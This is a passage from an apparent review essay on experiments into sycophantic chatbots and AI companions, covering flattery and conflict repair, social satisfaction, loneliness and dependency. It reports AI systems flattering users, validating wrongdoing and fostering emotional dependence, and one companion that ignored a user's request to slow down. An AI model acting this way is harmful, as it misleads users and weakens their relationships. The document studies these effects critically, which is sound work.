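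### The three experiments

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on the effects of flattery with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had approved of what they did. Each participant read a reply that either approved of their conduct or said they were wrong, as the Reddit readers had, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma.

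In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot, sending it eight messages. In half of the conditions, the chatbot took the participant's side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and in the other half it disapproved.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later used the same measures and gives their wording. The three statements about repair were that the participant should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again.

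| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, flattery compared with criticism | Willingness to repair, flattery compared with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

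The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. People know far more about their own quarrels than about an imaginary one and have usually made up their minds already, so a chatbot is less able to persuade them. Judging from the reported figures, average willingness to repair was about 4.9 after a critical chat and 4.4 after a flattering one, so people who had the flattering chat were still, on average, slightly inclined to make amends.

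Participants' letters to the other person give some idea of what these ratings mean in practice. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a letter for researchers takes more effort than giving a rating, but it is much easier than handing a letter to a friend.

### Why tone and source made no difference

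In the first experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and humanlike, the other neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. In the second experiment, they told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written every reply. Participants who were told it came from a person trusted the source more and rated the advice more highly, but flattery affected both groups equally.

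The likely reason is that the replies gave people an excuse, and an excuse works equally well whoever supplies it and whether the tone is brusque or tender. Once Ruth has read that she was only being honest, she can repeat this to herself without thinking about where it came from. With about 800 people in each experiment, the researchers could still have missed a modest effect of style or source.

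Warning people about flattery may not help much either. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 2,610 people the flattering chatbot and showed some of them a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Everyone in this study received flattery, so it can't confirm that flattery makes people less willing to repair a conflict.

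These results suggest that a plain assistant that approves of everything could do as much damage as a charming companion, or more if people think it is neutral. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought its source was objective. Some participants described flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest" when the chatbots had only echoed their views. People may not discount software's approval the way they discount the approval of a loyal friend who always takes their side.

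### Whether users want to be flattered

Participants preferred the flattering chatbot even though it served them worse. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They also trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9% more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a similar result for discussions of opinions, in which users rated a deliberately objective AI 0.78 points lower for respect (out of five) than an ordinary one.

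Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy. That seems right, but companies may not gain by increasing it either. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, users found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Existing products may already be about as flattering as users like.

### What the comparison can show

The experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition because, the researchers explain, participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The half-point gap in the live chat could therefore have come from flattery, criticism or both, as with praise and blame in the ChatGPT email experiment.

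If flattery makes people less willing to apologise, Ruth would have been readier to do so had she never opened the chatbot. If instead criticism makes people more willing, the chatbot left her no worse off, but she missed the benefit of a franker adviser. That missed benefit still counts against the chatbot if she would otherwise have rung Helen and Helen would have been frank. It counts for much less if she would have asked nobody, or somebody who just agreed with her.

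Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment did include a condition without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Before each decision they stated their leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted it would move people further apart.

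With the more sycophantic chatbot, this benefit disappeared, and people decided much as they did with no chat at all, rather than becoming more extreme. In quarrels, too, flattery may only remove the benefit of good advice, though self-respect is less at stake in an investment decision, and people probably want an excuse more when they have hurt a friend.

Two other results suggest caution. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in donations between people who had talked to the AI (£25.80 on average), a human (£28.30) or nobody (£30.40), although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that one conversation with a flattering chatbot, compared with a neutral one, neither increased blame towards the other person nor reduced perspective-taking.

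### One verdict or a lasting change

Even if flattery does make users less willing to repair a conflict, it may do so only by changing their view of that conflict, without changing how they approach conflicts in general. People who believe they were in the right have less reason to apologise, however well they tolerate conflict. The statements about repair concern what participants *should* do, so they partly measure whether participants think they owe the other person anything.

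It also matters whether the user was actually wrong. Reddit readers had at least voted on who was at fault in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats, so the critical chatbot may have pressed some people to apologise when they didn't need to.

The argument about companions requires a more general change, in which months of approval leave Ruth less able to hear that she has hurt someone, even when she knows it is true. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries about this kind of change, in which people lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). The experiments did not measure those skills. Participants had one exchange about one conflict, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether they apologised or how they handled their next quarrel.

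A test of the larger claim would give people flattering or candid advice for several months, then take the chatbot away and observe how they handle a new disagreement. If the flattered group listened less to the other person or gave up sooner than the others, their tolerance of conflict would have changed. Even without such a change, a smaller effect could add up. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot after every quarrel may skip a few apologies a year they would otherwise have made, and friendships can end that way.

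## Whether easy understanding changes what people expect of friends and family

A flattering chatbot could also affect Ruth's friendship with Helen, who has no part in the quarrel with Owen. Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot about Owen before she rings Helen. It grasps her point from a few lines and agrees that three cancellations would upset anyone. With Helen, she has to explain which dinner she means, correct a misunderstanding and answer a question that seems beside the point. Ruth may now find Helen slow to understand, even though Helen is no slower than she was last year.

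A machine that understands at once could, by contrast, make the ordinary effort of being understood by a person seem like a fault. In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley distinguished two standards that people apply to a relationship. People judge how satisfied they are against what they have come to expect, and decide whether to stay by comparing the relationship with their best alternative. A chatbot could raise Ruth's expectations without offering a real alternative to Helen, so Ruth might see Helen as often as before but enjoy it less.

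The chatbot's easy understanding can change what Ruth expects of Helen only if Ruth sees the two as offering the same kind of thing. Few people think less of a friend for being slower at arithmetic than a calculator, because they want different things from each.

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who also ran the warning-label study, tested the idea in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They carried out five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026.

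### Three versions of GPT-4o

The researchers made three chatbots from the same November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

The sycophantic version needed only one set of instructions, which told the model to agree with and support the user. The neutral version took two steps because language models tend to affirm people even without being told to. The model first wrote a reply with no instruction about taking sides, and a second pass then removed any remaining validating language. For the challenging version, the researchers took the neutral version's instructions and added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

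The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism but had no neutral version. Comparing the sycophantic version with a neutral one fills that gap, because neither criticises the user. If the two versions have different effects on how users see their friends, affirmation is the likely cause.

However, an edit that removes validation could easily remove sympathy too, such as a remark that a week sounds exhausting, which doesn't take anyone's side. Some of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from warmth.

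The neutral version is also unlike the chatbots that most people use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, users rated an ordinary AI 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for one designed to be objective. The ordinary AI's ratings did not differ significantly from the ratings of two versions designed to be sycophantic. So the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim's studies probably feels more like a commercial product to use than the neutral one does.

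### What people want from friends and what the chatbot supplied

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and rated how important it would be to get each of four kinds of support. Half of the ratings were about support from a particular person they were close to, and half were about support from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rated the support they received.

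| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from an AI (d) | Rated higher from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 | 0.07 |

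The differences in informational support, such as advice, were not statistically significant, so sycophancy added most to the kinds of support that people particularly want from friends and family. That gives Ruth some reason to compare the chatbot with Helen. But the second study only compared two chatbots, so it does not show that the sycophantic one understood people as well as a friend would.

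### Expecting the next conversation to be harder

In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally consult about their situation. They discussed the situation with one of the two chatbots, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person they had named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

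The contrast mechanism predicts the first result, but there is another possible explanation. Someone who has just heard that they are right may expect a friend to disagree, and may be correct that winning that friend over will take longer. They would then have become more attached to their own view, without necessarily raising their standards for friends.

Nobody in the study went on to have the conversation, and such forecasts can be too pessimistic. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people describe an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to a stranger found that person much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02), although participants who had wanted a human listener received less emotional support than they had hoped for.

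That makes the feeling of having talked enough more worrying than its modest size suggests. If Ruth thinks the subject is closed, she won't ring Helen, so she won't discover that Helen is easier to talk to than she feared or hear the news about Helen's mother. But if someone has already told four friends about the same quarrel, feeling that they have talked enough may spare a fifth from hearing about it.

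### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The fourth study was a randomised trial with 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned each participant to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group without one. The chatbot users had 12 sessions over three weeks. In each session, they picked one of 16 personal topics, such as a relationship, a career decision or a habit, and exchanged at least seven turns with the chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier sessions.

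These are the main differences between users of the sycophantic and neutral versions:

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, on a 7-point scale | 5.51 with the sycophantic version, 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.20) |
| How much more understood people felt by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points with the sycophantic version, 0.56 with the neutral one (d = 0.25) |
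| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic version (d = 0.19) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |

This pattern fits the contrast mechanism fairly well. Both groups felt about equally understood by the people around them, so those people had apparently not become less understanding. But users of the sycophantic version felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot, and were less satisfied with their interactions with people. In the researchers' statistical model, the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But such a model can't prove the order of events. A participant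 disappointed in their friends for some other reason might report both lower satisfaction and a narrower gap.

Where people wanted to go for advice changed early in the trial and stayed changed for the rest of the three weeks. Such a quick change suggests a shift in expectations rather than a loss of skill. The trial ended when the sessions did, so it doesn't show how long the shift would last after people stopped using the chatbot.

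Neither people with weak social ties nor people who already trusted AI advice were more affected than others. This counts against the idea that only isolated users are at risk, but the effects were so small that the trial could easily have missed differences between subgroups.

People did not score lower on humility after three weeks of agreement, which suggests that it had not made them surer of their own judgment in general. Nor did they rate themselves more favourably against the average person. They did rate themselves slightly more favourably against the particular people in their lives (d = 0.11), but chance could explain the difference.

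### Why time with others might not change

The null result for time with other people offers only limited reassurance, because users of both versions had the same number of sessions. Comparing them can show whether sycophancy keeps people from their friends, but not whether using a chatbot at all does.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person, spent more time socialising and became less lonely than those who stopped for one day. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

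Most of these participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. Some said that without it, they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. So an assistant may reduce contact between people by being useful, whether or not it flatters them. For example, a colleague who is no longer asked about a spreadsheet also misses the chat that would have followed.

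### How large the difference in satisfaction is

Comparing random pairs of people makes an effect size of 0.20 easier to picture. Pick one user of the sycophantic version and one user of the neutral version. With bell-shaped scores that are equally spread in both groups, the chance that the first is less satisfied than the second is

P = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.20 ÷ 1.414) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 0.56

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. So the sycophantic user is the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time. If the chatbots had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

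The gap of 0.19 points is about what you would see if one person in five marked their satisfaction a point lower and everybody else answered as before. Both groups were still well above the middle of the scale. Nobody could tell from one person's score which chatbot they had used, and a friend would be unlikely to notice the change. But just 12 conversations produced the effect, and some people have that many in a day. It is not known whether more use would add to it.

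### Other reasons why satisfaction might fall

The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four primary outcomes (feeling understood by people, humility, self-flattery and preference for AI advice), only the last differed significantly between the two versions. A trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a difference by chance. The satisfaction result remained significant after a correction for comparing several groups (adjusted p = 0.022), but another trial should replicate it with satisfaction as a primary outcome before anyone relies on it.

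The comparison also lacks a baseline of people without a chatbot. The paper's main text gives satisfaction scores only for users of the sycophantic and neutral versions, so we can't tell whether flattery lowered satisfaction or impartial advice raised it. A neutral chatbot that explained Helen's side of a disagreement might well improve Ruth's next evening with her. If the contrast mechanism is right, users of the sycophantic version should also be less satisfied than people without a chatbot.

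Users of the sycophantic version felt better understood than users of the version that challenged their reasoning. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more certain of their views. But being challenged apparently did people no emotional harm over the three-week trial. The three versions did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being, and there were signs that using any of them was slightly better for well-being than using none.

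Bad advice could also explain the lower satisfaction. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user's own interests, and its users said they were more likely to act on it. If the chatbot encouraged Ruth to tell Helen exactly what she thought of her lateness, they might have a worse evening, and Ruth would be less satisfied with it even if her standards had not risen. In that case, the chatbot would need to give better advice but could still be quick to understand.

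Flattery might also turn users against the people they describe. The researchers' additional study, a preregistered one with 1,099 participants, counts against this. It found no increase in blame and no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation.

The result may be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding on willingness to repair a conflict, because their comparison group had heard criticism and the two studies measured different outcomes. If Ruth comes to see the affair as an unlucky misunderstanding, she can decide that she has nothing to apologise for without thinking any worse of Owen. Together, the two results suggest that flattery may lead users to excuse themselves more than to condemn the other person. However, the additional study covered a single conversation, so it doesn't rule out resentment building up over twelve.

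Lower satisfaction can also be justified. A woman whose friends talk over her may learn from a patient chatbot what it is like to be listened to, and then judge those friends more accurately. The trial didn't distinguish cases like hers from those of people who had grown impatient with good friends.

All 16 topics were personal matters, where uncritical agreement can easily do harm. But Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. So the results apply to people who regularly discuss personal problems with a chatbot, and probably much less to people who use one for tasks like finding a recipe.

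Finally, none of the five studies measured the care participants gave other people. A person can find friends a little less satisfying and still help them when they need it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as a question for future research, that sycophantic AI might affect how people give support as well as how they receive it, since fewer or shallower conversations would mean less practice in taking another's perspective.

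### Which version people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version were more likely to praise its objectivity.

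If users could choose a style, many would therefore pick the one that might make their friends seem less satisfying. But 45% chose one of the other two styles, even though ease matters a lot in a three-turn conversation. People choosing an adviser for the next year might give more weight to objectivity.

Shi and colleagues found a similar preference for ease when they offered people a choice between an AI and a human stranger. Most chose the AI. On average, those who did expected slightly less emotional support from it than from a human, but far less judgment. This suggests they were avoiding judgment more than seeking better understanding.

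After talking to an AI for five minutes, 70% of participants said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers assigned partners at random, and the effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally wanted.

A longer study with 981 people suggests that this is more than a passing mood. Participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, on topics that varied by group. At the beginning and end, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

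| Subject of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% before, 43% after | 83% before, 72% after |
| Open-ended | 25% before, 34% after | 81% before, 75% after |
| Non-personal | 20% before, 19% after | 83% before, 82% after |

Daily use alone did little to change people's preferences. Preferences shifted when people used the chatbot for conversations they might have had with a friend, which is also when the contrast mechanism should operate. Of the chatbot's behaviors, validating users' feelings was the strongest predictor of choosing an AI afterwards. This is a correlation, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate. Most participants said they would still choose a human, but the study did not check whom they turned to.

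### Users of AI boyfriends

Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 15 women and one man who used "With-you", an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. One woman found it quicker and more convenient than her friends. Another, a 22-year-old student, said the AI had given her a more idealised picture of a partner, and that if she could not find someone like him, "maybe I'd rather not date at all." But a third used it to practise dating and become more confident with real people.

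*The AI Amplifier Effect* also interviewed people who had romantic relationships with AI. One woman said that she used her AI as a substitute when friends did not satisfy her, and that she became upset as soon as anyone disagreed with her. After she used an AI to simulate her dog, she spent less time with the real one, grew more bothered by cleaning up after it, and said she would have abandoned it if her partner had not stopped her.

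This is a failure of care as well as dissatisfaction. However, the same woman suspected that she had narcissistic personality disorder and said she enjoyed bullying her AI until it apologised, so she may have had little patience before she used one. Another interviewee said that her relationship with her human partner improved once the AI had eased her stress. The study's explanation is that AI amplifies users' existing tendencies. This fits both women, but it would be more informative if it could be used to predict who will get worse.

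Even users who liked With-you often complained that closeness came too easily. It called them "baby" almost at once, though they expected affection to grow slowly. When one woman asked it to slow down, it replied that it was her husband. It also took more effort than it first seemed to, because users had to keep reminding it who they were. It forgot what they had told it and once addressed the student by a stranger's name.

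These users valued being known partly because it takes a person time to get to know them. The contrast mechanism works only if people accept a machine's quick understanding as real. Someone who sees little value in it has less reason to hold a slower friend to the same standard.

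## What weeks of companion use do to people's social lives

An AI companion could weaken care by taking up the Thursday evening when Ruth would have phoned Helen, even if it doesn't change what Ruth expects of her. This displacement, whether of time with people or of confiding in them, matters because people practise care mostly on those they see and talk to.

### Displacement and its rivals

Companion use might instead supplement human contact. Ruth might talk to the chatbot at two in the morning, when she would otherwise lie awake, and still ring Helen on Thursday. Chatting with it might also prompt her to seek out people, if rehearsing a conversation makes her less nervous about having it or a pleasant chat leaves her wanting more company.

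| Account | Time with people | Confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls as use rises, and recovers when use stops | Move from friends to the machine |
| Supplement | Stays the same | Friends hear as much as before |
| Return to people | Rises after a while | Friends hear more than before |

Each of the three accounts may be true of some people. Most studies measure loneliness, which is a poor way to tell the accounts apart. A companion that comforts people well could make them less lonely and still displace their friends, and might displace them more because it comforts so well. If it displaced friends but comforted people badly, they would end up lonelier. So finding no change in loneliness doesn't rule out any of the three accounts.

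### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle. They asked both groups to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days and to send in screenshots as proof. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on more than six days a week.

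The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with friends and family) or how much people thought the task had helped or harmed their relationships. But with only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.20, the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots.

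The study also could not detect whether time with the chatbot replaced time with other people. The word games took the same ten minutes a day, so they would have displaced just as much. And ten minutes a day is three and a half hours over three weeks, which most people can find without neglecting a friend.

The groups did differ in their desire to connect. On a scale from 1 to 5, chatbot users averaged 1.95 after one week and 1.94 after two, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the people playing word games. By day 21 there was no significant difference. This gives some support to the idea that companions lead people back to human contact, and is evidence against the fear that they remove the loneliness that prompts people to call a friend. However, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and the questions didn't specify that the company had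 to be human. Someone used to chatting with Replika every day might have had Replika in mind. People can also want support because they are having a bad week.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their social health scores. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale didn't detect, or people who grow fond of a chatbot may give it too much credit.

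Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the chatbot users were still using Replika, while 40 of the word-game players were still playing. So the chatbot was not especially habit-forming for people who used it because researchers asked them to. People who seek out a companion might spend hours a day with it, and they may respond differently.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and said they increasingly liked spending time with people. This fits the idea that chatbots supplement human company or lead people back to it better than the idea that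 they displace it, though people who like company more don't necessarily seek it out more. The best experimental evidence for displacement is still Zhao and colleagues' study of people who gave up AI for two weeks, though it mostly concerned practical use rather than company.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or a diary

Some early experiments raised hopes that a chatbot could be as good as a person. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared conversations with a chatbot, with a human, and with a chatbot that posed as a human called Jessie and paused as if to type. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), the research found that companions relieved loneliness, but a critic objected that it had looked only at short-term effects.

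In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li tested whether the relief would build up over two weeks. The preregistered trial had 296 first-term university students. Each day, depending on their group, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

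Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). A student could therefore reasonably conclude each evening that Sam was helping, but still be just as lonely at the end of the two weeks.

The trial shows that how much users lose by talking to a companion depends on what it replaces. A student who talks to Sam instead of texting a classmate gives up something that would have made her less lonely. If she talks to Sam instead of keeping a diary, she loses nothing and may feel better that evening. But the trial does not show whether students left to themselves would use Sam in place of texting or in place of a diary. First-year students also have unusually good chances of meeting people, and a stranger on the same course might become a real friend. Elizabeth Dunn, the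 study's senior author, suggests that companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly.

The messages also contained evidence about care. Students were less likely to respond with empathy to Sam than to a person, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li thinks this may explain the trial's result, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The trial did not test that explanation, and texting a person differs from talking to Sam in many other ways, including the prospect of meeting in person.

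A smaller experiment from Singapore also compared a chatbot with a journal. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students spent five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, for at least five minutes each time. Half did the journal first. Students rated AI's empathy at 68 out of 100 after the week with ChatGPT, compared with 52 after the journal. But their loneliness, how connected they felt to others, and how understood and cared for they felt by other people did not differ significantly.

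Self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling, at 2.72 on a four-point scale versus 2.63 (d = 0.29). The researchers suggest that journaling prompts more reflection. But self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures, and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.045). If the ten measures were independent and neither activity had an effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

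### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly the AI encouraged users to form a relationship with it. The researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK census. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

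The researchers altered an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards a particular trait:

adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1, the most relationship-seeking setting, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and seemed invested in the user, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

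The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on social health, a measure combining loneliness and social connectedness. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This is a much firmer null result than the Replika trial's, because an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. But everyone in the comparison talked to an AI, so the result shows only that warmer and colder AIs had similar effects.

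The connectedness scale is also not well suited to detecting displacement over four weeks. One item counts the relatives and friends people see or hear from at least once a month. If Ruth rang Helen once in the month instead of four times, her answer would not change.

People's desire for AI company did change. At the end of the month, those with a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and each week they were sadder when the conversations ended, both by about 6 points out of 100. Yet they had started to tire of it. They found their AI 11 points more engaging than the colder versions at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

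Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI. The label seems too strong, because "wanting" here meant sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can also want more of an AI and still want to see their friends as much as before. Still, if people keep seeking something that no longer pleases them much and does nothing for their loneliness, they have less time for other things. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it may displace healthier activities, though the trial did not track what participants gave up.

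### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the form of the conversation (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and its subject (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

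None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. AI Frontiers had reported in May 2025 that voice conversations reduced loneliness and dependence compared with text, as long as people did not use them too much, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of voice.

The paper reports that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In related data that AI Frontiers describes, the heaviest tenth of users were more than twice as likely as the lightest tenth to seek emotional support from ChatGPT, and almost three times as likely to be distressed if it was unavailable. These are correlations, even though they come from a randomised trial, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. The correlations were also small, with coefficients that Guingrich and Graziano put at no more than about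 0.06 in either direction.

Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no comparison group that did not use ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused these changes. It may have displaced friends but comforted people enough to make up for it, but a change in the weather could explain the results just as well.

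Shi and colleagues' figures on where people would take personal problems seem to come from the same trial, since the number of participants, the length and the topics all match. If so, people who had personal conversations became more willing to confide in an AI and less willing to confide in a human, but they did not spend detectably more or less time with others than the other groups did. People may therefore start to confide less in their friends before they see less of them. Ruth, for example, could still see Helen every week but no longer tell her anything important.

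### Character.AI users with few friends

The people in these trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) instead surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. Another paper by Zhang's group, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), followed Character.AI users for about a year.

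Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being. They also tended to have fewer close friends and relatives, but the link was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for company. So most people with few friends don't turn to a chatbot for company, and many of the people who use one that way have friends.

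Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, heavier use was linked to higher well-being, with a regression slope of 0.30. Adding the study's adjustment of −0.31 for companionship users brings their slope to about zero. The same calculation for self-disclosure, meaning how readily people told chatbots personal things, gives companionship users a clearly negative slope, so those who disclosed more tended to have lower well-being.

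| Main reason for use | Change in well-being with heavier use | Change in well-being with more self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, productivity and so on | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | −0.01 | −0.30 |

For companionship users, heavy use was no worse than light use, but it lacked the benefit that seemed to go with heavy use elsewhere. Disclosure to chatbots looks more worrying, because disclosure to people usually goes with closer relationships and better well-being. But the users who disclosed most also had more painful things to disclose. Of the most revealing conversations, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably have reported low well-being even without a chatbot.

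Zhang and colleagues found no support for the compensation hypothesis, which holds that chatbots make up for a lack of friends, so using them for company should most help people with small networks. People with few friends had lower well-being whether or not they used chatbots for company, and a statistical test favoured a model with no such benefit by about 6.5 to 1. The researchers did find support for the substitution hypothesis, which holds that heavy use weakens the benefit people get from their friends. Having more friends made less difference to the well-being of heavy users.

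But this second result could also mean that chatbots do compensate for having few friends. If friends matter less to heavy users, the same equation implies that heavier use went with higher well-being particularly among people with few friends. The slope of well-being on use is 0.25 − 0.11 × network size, with network size measured in standard deviations from the average. That gives 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above it. The data can't show which reading is right, because they come from a single survey.

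### Whether loneliness comes first

Lonely people may turn to companions, companions may make people lonelier, or both. The first possibility alone can make loneliness much more common among users than non-users. Suppose 20 of every 100 people are lonely, and a fifth of lonely people use a companion, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 4 lonely people and 8 others use one, so 33% of users are lonely, compared with 18% of non-users. Users are nearly twice as likely to be lonely, even though companions have not changed anyone.

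Surveys that question the same people several times can do better. In outline, researchers estimate two equations:

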